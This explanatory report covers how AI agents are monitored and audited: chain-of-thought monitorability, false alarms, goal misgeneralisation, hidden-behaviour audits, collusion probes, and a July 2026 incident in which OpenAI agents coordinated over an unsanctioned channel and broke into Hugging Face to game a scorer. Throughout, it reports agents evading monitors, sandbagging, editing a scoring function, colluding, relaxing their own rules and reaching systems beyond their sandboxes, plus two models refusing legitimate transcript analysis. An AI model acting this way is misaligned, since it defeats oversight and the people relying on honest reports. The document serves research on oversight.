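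OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade monitoring by instructing it to misbehave and avoid detection. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. Specialised monitors that saw the full trajectory caught nearly all the sabotage, but OpenAI's production system sometimes didn't give it a high enough priority to page the security team. Deliberate underperformance was the hardest behaviour to catch, and OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't do so reliably. On tasks that required extended reasoning, Astra showed no ability to hide that reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

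These tests show what Astra can do under instruction, not what it is inclined to do. OpenAI points out that in the simulated coding tasks Astra received 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than Sol (34 compared with 73). This is encouraging, but the flags come from a monitor, and Astra is generally harder to monitor even when the monitor sees the full trajectory, so some of the drop may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

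OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control increased, but it is quite confident that the model's architecture isn't the cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at that architecture, a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Their main worry was that other companies would take the technique further, until people couldn't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

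The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that standard measurements of monitorability be developed and used in deployment decisions. OpenAI says it will not accept a decline in monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. But good measurements may be hard to obtain. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a critique of Guan and colleagues' tests, argues that it is still unclear how much monitors of reasoning can catch.

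Overseers outside OpenAI may see even less. AISI found that the summaries of reasoning available to users were missing for up to 80% of some long simulated cybersecurity runs. A bank using Astra could therefore have a complete record of the agent's actions but little of its reasoning, while OpenAI had both.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Penalising a model for what appears in its chain of thought can make that reasoning less informative. Many researchers therefore recommend hiding the chain of thought from the graders that assign rewards in training. Monitors can still read it and alert people.

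OpenAI has adopted this rule but accidentally broke it. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's account of the mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories in the relevant part of training. OpenAI found no clear fall in monitorability, and the reviewer thought this removed about 80% of the extra concern. But the measurements could have missed an effect on rare kinds of reasoning, and some of the company's assurances relied on evidence it hadn't published.

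Anthropic has made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that graders had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to the post, Anthropic's risk assessment didn't rely much on chains of thought, so preserving their value had not been a top priority. One commenter argued that the graders were checking whether the model had finished a task, so its reasoning shouldn't have affected the score. Another thought the reasoning quite likely had affected the score.

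The post suggests checking 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% contained a chain of thought, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. An earlier fault in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of examples, and the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. Automated checks of every grader would be better at finding rare faults, and OpenAI found its own mistakes with an automated system.

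Redwood's reviewer also warns against focusing only on keeping graders away from a model's reasoning. Other parts of training may still make that reasoning less informative.

### False alarms and scarce reviewers

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take one million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

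- real alerts: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- false alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

The monitor scored 0.891 on g-mean², a metric that doesn't account for how rare harmful actions are. It raises 10,089 alerts, of which only 0.9% are real. At five minutes per alert, one person would need 841 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to read them all.

If reviewers have time for only 1,000 alerts and choose them at random, they will find about nine harmful actions. A better detection rate hardly helps them, but fewer false alarms do:

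| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Total alerts | Harmful actions found in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 9 |
| 100% | 1% | 10,099 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,090 | 83 |

In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) analyse a similar problem for regulators. In their mathematical model, a firm that has been caught can redesign its harmful conduct, so the regulator has to detect it again. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring can create more work without reducing total harm. When people with limited time must review what an AI system flags, the false alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

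Their model concerns firms that weigh penalties, which trained agents may not do. But an agent that tries another route after each refusal could overload reviewers in much the same way.

A second monitor can reduce the number of alerts that people must review. Suppose it reads the 10,089 alerts more carefully, keeping 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive 281 alerts, 81 of them real. They can read them all and will find nine times as many harmful actions as before, although the two monitors together miss 19 harmful actions, compared with 10 for the first monitor alone. This works only if the second monitor doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

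For that reason, it may be unwise to use the same model for both, or to have a model monitor copies of itself. A reader raised this objection to OpenAI's use of GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor internal coding agents. The staff member agreed that it was a concern, but said it currently made sense to use the most powerful models as the main monitors, and that the company also checked every trajectory with other models, including older ones.

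OpenAI seems to have kept the number of alerts manageable. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months this system monitored tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day. Many came from the company's own tests. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

A low number of alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed a lot. As evidence against the second explanation, OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had independently reported, as well as others they hadn't. But employees report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence that the monitor catches misbehaviour that is hard to spot.

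### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the agents it monitors, though this varies considerably between tasks. A company that spends $1 million running agents would spend roughly another $200,000 on monitoring them, excluding the cost of staff to read the alerts.

Checking everything quickly and only suspicious cases thoroughly can take much less computation than checking everything thoroughly. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach to cut the extra computation needed for its classifiers, which check models' outputs for rule violations, from 23% to about 1%. Monitoring agents this way may not save as much, because detecting a forbidden kind of answer is probably easier than working out whether a long series of actions was legitimate.

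Storing and processing the records also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen want the amount of monitoring to depend on the risk, as Chan and colleagues do for logs. High-stakes work needs skilled reviewers. Reviewers of loan decisions, for example, need the expertise to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one, so a business can't clear a backlog of reviews simply by hiring more people.

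Srikumar and Nguyen also point to sampling, as when network security teams record perhaps one data packet in 1,000. Sampling can estimate how often common events happen but is poorly suited to catching rare harm. In the example with 100 harmful actions in a million, a random sample of one action in every 1,000 would include, on average, 0.1 harmful actions.

Reviewing activity long afterwards can be expensive too. After its agents gained unauthorised access to government websites and other systems, OpenAI began searching 50 petabytes of data to find out what the agents had done. The Indian Express reports that the search costs more than $500,000 a day, even with AI doing much of the reading.

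## Working out what an agent has learned from its record

A monitor tries to catch bad behaviour as it happens, but an auditor often has the harder task of predicting what the agent will do in situations it hasn't met yet. Even a complete and accurate record may not be enough for this, because different policies can produce the same record.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with a simple video game, CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

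The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, as if it had learned "go right" instead of "get the coin". They call this goal misgeneralisation, which is when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Partial observability caused the problem in Lang and colleagues' examples, but here the program that assigned the reward had complete information, and the reward was correct. Both goals earned the same reward in every training level, though, so the rewards didn't favour either one. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier to learn.

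A little probability shows why more of the same evidence doesn't help. An auditor who is comparing the two goals should update like this:

odds after = odds before × P(record | get the coin) / P(record | go right)

In the training levels, both goals predict the same run, so the fraction is 1. If the odds start out even, they stay even no matter how many of these levels the agent plays.

Now suppose the auditor moves the coin. An agent that wants coins might pick it up 95% of the time, while one that goes right might hit it by accident 10% of the time. If the agent runs past the coin, the odds favour "go right" by 0.90 to 0.05, or 18 to 1. After a second such run, the odds are 324 to 1.

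A little variation in training also helped. When just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough. But there is no general rule for how much variation an agent needs. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within an area in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on the location until that area was quite large.

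### Testing instead of watching

"Go right" is only a hypothesis, since the agent could have been heading for the wall. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

Looking inside the system would have suggested the wrong answer. Besides its policy, the agent had a critic, a component that estimates how many points the agent can expect from its current position. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An auditor who relied on the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

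Even "go right" only approximates what the agent learned. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin seems to have had some influence.

In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nobody could have learned from its training runs that it would favour colour over shape, because the target had always been both yellow and a diagonal line.

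Some ambiguities don't matter to an auditor. An agent that values each coin at 20 points will behave exactly like one that values each coin at 10. But the goals "get the coin" and "go right" are worth telling apart, because they lead to different behaviour once someone moves the coin.

A log may already contain a few cases that help show which rule an agent follows. Suppose the York booking agent chooses either the cheapest suitable hotel or the first one on the list. If the cheapest was further down the list in 20 of 1,000 logged searches, only those 20 can help the auditor tell which, because both rules pick the same hotel in the other 980.

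If the log has no such exceptions, the auditor needs to run the agent again with the list in a different order. This requires the agent and a realistic copy of its environment, which the log doesn't include. As with the unlisted storeroom in the airport, the test may still miss a goal that the auditor hasn't thought of, such as booking hotels with attractive photographs.

An auditor can't work out the policy from the training rewards alone either, because the learning method also matters. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained with the coin always at the far right, then kept learning in levels where the coin could be elsewhere. The paper reports that the agent learned to pursue the coin, even though it received no information about rewards in those later levels.

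### Rules extracted from an accurate record

Auditors can't read millions of recorded steps, so they need a summary. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a summary written as simple rules shows that two agents have learned the same thing. Liu trained eight agents independently on each of two small control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it swings a jointed arm upwards.

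The records were very reliable. A program replayed about 2.9 million recorded steps and got exactly the same result each time. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of a record, the checking program rejected the copy.

To make the agents comparable, Liu described every state in the same way. A CartPole state has four measurements, such as the pole's angle, and Liu divided each into four ranges, giving 4⁴ = 256 possible descriptions. Each rule pairs one description with the direction an agent pushes in states that fit it. Liu kept a rule only if the agent had pushed in that direction at least eight times, and at least 70% of the time, in those states.

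The overlap between two agents' rule sets, A and B, is the number of rules they share divided by the number of different rules they have in total:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average overlap among the 28 pairs of CartPole agents was 0.56. Liu compared the choices of one pair, whose overlap was 0.58. These two agents shared 77 rules out of about 133, and none of their rules contradicted each other. But on 10,000 new states, they chose the same push only 51.4% of the time. Always guessing each agent's more common push would have been right 51.3% of the time.

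There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- **The rules left a lot out.** On average, an agent's rules covered only 48% of the steps in new runs, though where they applied they matched the agent's own choice 89% of the time.
- **The descriptions were coarse.** Two agents that each push left in 70% of the states under one description have the same rule, but they might agree in as few as 40% of those states.
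- **The rules came from training.** The agents were still changing then and chose their actions partly at random, while the 51.4% describes the finished agents.
- **The agents ended up in different states.** In the states the second agent visited, the first pushed left 4,994 times out of 5,000, while the second pushed left 2,604 times. In the first agent's states, the second pushed right every time, while the first pushed right 2,528 times.

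The last of these would explain why agreement was so close to half. In the states the other agent visited, each agent strongly favoured pushing in one direction, so the two agreed whenever the other happened to push in that direction. Liu considers this plausible but can't rule out the coarse descriptions as a cause.

The two agents compared also differed widely in skill. The first kept the pole up for the maximum of 500 steps, while the second, the worst of the eight, managed about 131, so it isn't very surprising that they behaved differently. The paper's abstract presents the result as a finding about the agents in general, which one pair can't support.

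In Acrobot, the average overlap was only 0.10. Liu combined the eight agents' rules into a single policy and, when the rules conflicted, followed the one that its agent had obeyed most consistently. This policy scored −443, worse than the −187 from choosing among the conflicting rules at random. Liu then extracted the rules again from the same records, using the action each agent rated highest instead of the one it had actually taken. This time the most consistent rule scored −142 and a random one −234, so two reasonable ways of summarising the same records led to opposite conclusions about which method was better.

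During training, Liu also forced CartPole agents to obey rules extracted from their own earlier behaviour. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from these forced choices. The program never dropped a rule, because an agent that has to follow a rule can't produce evidence against it. An auditor should also be careful with the log of an agent that works behind a strict filter, since good behaviour in that log may be due to the filter.

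This is a single-author study of two small tasks, and it doesn't show how often similar summaries hide different behaviour. But it gives a clear example of this, in which the records were accurate.

### Looking for behaviour that a model won't admit to

An auditor with access to a language model can question it and test it under many conditions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI investigator does this.

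The researchers made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Most of the work used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. With the more effective of two methods, the share of questions that drew a confession fell from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents, and from 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations.

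The investigator could talk to a model and change its instructions, and in most versions of the test it also had extra tools. At the end, it listed up to ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any of them matched the real one. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded about 37% of the time. It was good at finding behaviours that appear in almost every reply, such as flattery, but often missed those that need a trigger. One model gave only enthusiastic feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator that doesn't mention Anthropic will see nothing unusual in that model, however long the conversation lasts.

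The two best tools raised the success rate above 50%. In both, a helper model writes varied prompts that get the model under investigation to produce text outside its usual role as an assistant. One tool asks the model to write what a user might say. The model that favoured Anthropic staff had trained on conversations with them, so it wrote messages such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety." These messages gave the investigator a condition to vary, and the model became enthusiastic when the investigator sent them back.

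Tools that examine a model's internal workings gave mixed results. The best were activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations. In one group of models, they raised the success rate for identifying opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. But they beat plain conversation on only 8 of the 14 behaviours in that group, and their answers were sometimes too vague to be useful.

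The investigator often failed even when a tool produced the evidence it needed. Sometimes it used a good tool five or ten times and then went back to ordinary conversation, or wasted time on a false lead. At other times it saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as incidental. Better tools may therefore help little until investigators get better at using them.

The success rates are generous in one way, because the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, while in a real audit someone would have to investigate all ten guesses. The rates also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Behaviours learned from documents were much easier to find than those learned from conversations. Behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training could resemble either kind, so the results are better for comparing tools than for predicting how often a real audit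 would succeed.

### AI systems as readers of the record

An auditor may have the right records but be unable to read them all. When METR investigated July's break-in at Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse them. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how far investigators can trust such analysis.

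Hall and Thompson used transcripts that METR had collected from agents working on benchmark tasks. Human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour in them. Hall and Thompson asked several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, to find the same cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do.

With false alarms on 5% of the innocent transcripts, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass.

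The sandbagging figure may overstate how easily real concealment can be detected. Researchers typically produced these examples by telling an agent to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning. An agent that hid its abilities for its own reasons might leave different or fewer clues.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models aren't suitable where an auditor has to catch nearly every case, because of the false alarms, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The difference arises because an auditor who knows the error rates can correct a total without knowing which alerts are wrong. If p is the true share of bad transcripts, the share the model flags is

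f = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where TPR is the true positive rate, as before, and FPR is the proportion of innocent transcripts it flags. Rearranging gives

p = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a model flags 80% of the transcripts that contain a certain behaviour and 5% of those that don't. If it flags 8.75% of all transcripts, the estimated share that contain the behaviour is (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 5%. This estimate is correct even though more than half of the flagged transcripts don't contain the behaviour.

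The correction is much less reliable for rare behaviour. If only 0.1% of transcripts are bad, the model will flag 5.075%. An auditor who thinks the false positive rate is 4.9% instead of 5% will estimate that 0.23% are bad, more than twice the true figure. One who thinks it is 5.1% will get a negative estimate. This is a serious limitation, because most of the behaviour that worries safety researchers is presumably rare.

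METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. If an agent writes that it has permission to use a password, such a reader may report this as fact. METR also warned that its methods would not have worked if the reader itself had been deceptive. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether a model judges other models from the same company fairly.

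Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to analyse the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a differently worded prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's original so that they could compare the results.

### What outside auditors need

The most informative tests require access to the model as well as its transcripts. An outside auditor needs the transcripts to find suspicious behaviour and the model to test whether that behaviour persists when conditions change. Both take a lot of computing capacity. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent about $400,000 on its Hugging Face analysis and had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for higher usage limits, which rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, reading them all once would take 65 minutes at the lower limit and 6.5 minutes at the higher one. The difference matters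 when each result leads the auditor to another question.

Auditors also increasingly want access before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. A dangerous model could also do harm inside the company long before the public gets it. The risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. For similar reasons, METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing a whole company periodically over assessing one model at its release.

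In October 2026, METR proposed terms for such assessments. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and be open about what assessors couldn't see or had to remove. Private interviews could reveal problems that no log contains, such as a test that ran without monitoring. METR had already called for clearer disclosure standards in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, after a trial assessment of several companies.

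The day after METR made its proposal, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

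The first results show how much those redactions can matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had good visibility, but its readers have to take much of the analysis on trust. METR was still left with some doubt, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment concerned how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, not what a particular model has learned.

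OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo will get selected unreleased models, saved versions from different stages of training, relevant training data, records of flagged behaviour, and the computing capacity to run its own tests.

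Apollo plans to use this access to assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Activity logs provide the most direct evidence on the third claim. To assess the others, Apollo will need to examine how OpenAI trained the models and test what they do in situations that the logs don't cover.

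## Detecting coordination among agents

Most of the monitors and audits described so far examine one agent at a time. But agents working in groups can cause harm that doesn't show up in any single agent's log.

Suppose a meal-kit company runs two agents. One sends a printing firm the names of customers who have paused their deliveries, with the dates, for welcome-back cards. The other sends the same firm customers' names and addresses for a leaflet campaign. An auditor who read only one agent's log would probably see a routine task, but the printing firm can match the names in the two lists to work out which homes will be empty and when.

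Agents can divide up a plan so that one suggests an idea, another finds the information and a third carries out what looks like an ordinary request. No single chain of thought contains the whole plan, so a monitor that reads each one separately may miss it. This is collusion if the plan serves the agents or a shared hidden aim at the expense of their assigned goal. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers divided an attack among several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

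An overseer can read agents' logs together but has to decide which ones to combine. Eight agents form 247 possible groups of two or more, and 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs, not counting larger groups. When there are many agents, the overseer can't check every combination and needs clues about which logs to compare, such as a shared customer, a shared service or a sudden burst of messages.

The overseer also needs access to all the logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The meal-kit company holds both logs, so it could find its own mistake. If a marketing agency ran the leaflet agent, neither organisation could find the problem from its own records.

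### Comparing messages with actions

Even an overseer who sees everything needs a way to tell collusion from teamwork. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study this in tasks where agents are supposed to cooperate, such as sharing out software tickets or arranging transfers of hospital patients. The agents discuss their plans over several rounds, then each makes its own choices. The researchers can calculate how good any combination of choices is for the whole group.

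They measure collusion in actions by regret, which is how much a group's choices lower the score:

regret = F(x\*) − F(x_S, x_rest)

Here F is the score on the assigned task, x\* is the set of choices the agents make in normal operation, x_S is the suspected group's choices, and x_rest is a fixed baseline for the other agents' choices. The group counts as collusive if the regret reaches a chosen threshold, Δ.

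Suppose four agents normally score 20 by sharing out tickets. Two of them privately agree to take the easy tickets, and the score falls to 14. The regret is 6, so the pair is collusive if the threshold Δ is 5 but not if it is 10. The auditor can also calculate, without rerunning the agents, what the score would have been if the pair had chosen differently.

Innocent-sounding messages can't reduce the regret, because it depends only on actions. But regret doesn't reveal why the score fell. Two agents that misunderstood the tickets could also lose the group 6 points. Nakamura and colleagues therefore have a language model judge the agents' messages separately, and the two measures can disagree:

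| | Messages look collusive | Messages look innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **High regret** | Open collusion | Hidden collusion, or a mistake |
| **Low regret** | "Collusion on paper" | Ordinary cooperation |

In "collusion on paper", agents plan to collude but often choose actions that don't carry out the plan. They may coordinate badly, or the task may give them no good way to collude. An overseer who read only the messages would overestimate the damage, but the score alone wouldn't show that the agents had planned to collude and might succeed next time.

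A hidden aim can also leave no trace in an agent's choices. Nakamura and colleagues describe an agent as if it were maximising

(1 − λ) × F_task + λ × F_hidden

where λ is the weight on the hidden aim. Suppose one choice is worth 10 to the assigned task and 0 to the hidden aim, and another is worth 7 and 5. With λ = 0.3, the first choice scores 7 and the second 6.4, so the agent behaves exactly like an honest one. It switches only when λ exceeds 0.375. An auditor who sees only this choice can't tell an agent with no hidden aim from one that gives a hidden aim 30% of the weight.

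The researchers also gave two agents a private channel without suggesting any other aim. Most of the 19 models they tested showed some tendency to collude in these conditions, but the agents weren't necessarily plotting. In one exchange in the paper, an agent claims a job and proposes that the pair avoid duplicating work, which sounds like ordinary teamwork. A pair that settles its own plans first may leave worse jobs for everyone else without intending to.

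In the experiment, auditors can read every channel, including the private one, and they know exactly what the group is supposed to maximise. They may lack these advantages in practice. For example, a hospital could measure how long patients wait for transfers, but it might struggle to give a single score for how well its agents had balanced waiting times, staff workload and medical need.

### Probes that detected an instruction

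When messages look innocent, the developer can instead examine the agents' activations with a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in them. Mohsin and Rahman show that probes that had seemed almost perfect at detecting collusion were mostly detecting that someone had told an agent to collude.

The researchers simulated committees of three to eight agents. Each committee discussed a case in public for four rounds, then voted between a fair option and one that a hidden group wanted. The colluders received a private instruction to steer the vote without anyone noticing. Groups of two or more colluders also had a private channel that the monitor couldn't see. The monitor had access to the public messages and the activations behind them.

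Mohsin and Rahman score the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluder gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent agent. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe had scored close to 1 on an earlier benchmark, NARCBench, but every colluder there had been told to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score very high by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it.

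Mohsin and Rahman tested the NARCBench probe on agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused it. The probe could not tell the two groups apart, with an AUROC of 0.46. They also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that looks for agents whose internal state differs from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. If the two groups were the same size, about 51% of its flags would be correct, which is barely better than chance.

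They then trained a new probe with refusers among its innocent examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence about their decision to refuse, which made the groups easy to tell apart. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private material from the context, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

Another flaw in the earlier results was that the benchmark scored each discussion after the vote, when a rule that only checked who had voted for the colluders' option could reach an AUROC of 0.990. The same rule detected nothing before the vote, when an overseer could still intervene.

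Reading the public discussion was not a good substitute. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the hidden group's option before the vote. The best detector based on public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught only 5% of attempts, with false alarms in 1% of honest discussions. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Who Else Is In?* that full access to a conversation did not ensure detection.

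Activations seem to contain some information about the decision itself. In one test, agents received identical prompts and each chose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices could still partly separate agents that colluded from those that refused after the instruction was removed, with an AUROC of 0.73. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught only 45% of attempts, though this is much better than reading the public discussion.

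In another test, the researchers trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights, so no prompt mentioned collusion. Probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. The researchers preregistered this test, which makes the result more convincing, but they acknowledge that the probes might be detecting some other trace of the training.

Detecting an instruction to collude can still be useful. Mohsin and Rahman built a live alarm that caught 93% of attempts in the round when the instruction arrived, again with 1% false alarms. An overseer would presumably want to know that someone had asked an agent to rig a vote, even if the agent refused. But the overseer shouldn't treat the alarm as proof that the agent colluded, or retrain it on that basis. The probes also require access to the agents' activations, which a company renting its agents from several developers probably won't have.

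### Agents that approve each other's work

An organisation may ask agents to oversee one another, for instance by reviewing each other's code. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies how such oversight can fail even if nobody instructs the agents to collude.

In one experiment, two agents each complete a task and then judge the other's work, ten times in a row. The rule is to accept the work only after receiving the other agent's complete log. A log typically contains 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but in the main version of the experiment the agents can send each other only about 1,000. Agents that follow the rule should therefore always reject.

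The feedback teaches agents to break the rule against accepting work without the log. It marks a judgement as right or wrong according to whether the work was correct, and the work is correct about 87% of the time. Each judgement marked right earns 10 points, so an agent that always accepts earns 8.7 points on average and one that follows the rule earns 1.3. Agents remember this feedback between rounds. In an earlier study's records of the same game, 98 of 100 agents wrote themselves a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log.

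Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept work without the evidence. This is a broad use of the word, because the agents need not have made an agreement or intended to deceive anyone. But an overseer is misled either way, since two approvals suggest that someone has checked the work when nobody has.

An obvious remedy is to penalise an agent for accepting bad work. Suppose a right judgement earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty h for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. If the other agent is right with probability p, accepting without the log stops paying only when

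h > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

| How often the other agent is right | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 87% | More than 11.4 |
| 95% | More than 36 |
| 99% | More than 196 |

The better the agents are at their work, the larger the penalty has to be. The designer would also need to know how good they are, which may change during training.

PROVE instead makes the reward depend on the evidence. An agent with the complete log gains 1 point for a correct judgement and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it gets 0 for rejecting and loses 1 for accepting, even if the work is correct. Rejecting is therefore always better when the log is missing. But rejecting everything isn't the best strategy, because a correct judgement based on the log earns more.

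The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on fewer than 200 interactions of six rounds each. In ten-round tests on new tasks, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the evidence fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Training did not detectably change how well the agents did their own tasks. A trained agent also kept rejecting when paired with an untrained agent that accepted without evidence.

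Trained agents still received feedback that they were wrong to reject. They still sometimes wrote notes relaxing the rule, but followed these notes in the next judgement only 9% of the time, down from 72% before training. In a version where the agents could send complete logs, acceptances backed by a log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of all judgements, so the agents hadn't simply learned to reject.

This is good evidence that training can stop agents from approving work without the required evidence, at least in a simple game. But "verified evidence" here means only that a program checked that the complete log arrived, not that the agent read it carefully. An agent that accepted whenever a log arrived would still average 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 points, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so agents have fairly little incentive to read thousands of characters when the other agent is usually right.

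### The July 2026 incident

These experiments involve small groups in settings that researchers designed. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone coordinated the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes meant to keep them apart and off the internet. The great majority of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

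Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that had worked on a problem for a long time were also more likely to join the discussion.

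METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel, an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Agents began to specialise and give each other work. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was running. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own assigned task to get information for the others.

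The agents' main aim was to make the automatic scorer pass them on tasks they couldn't solve, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 took part. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been using the channel for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined.

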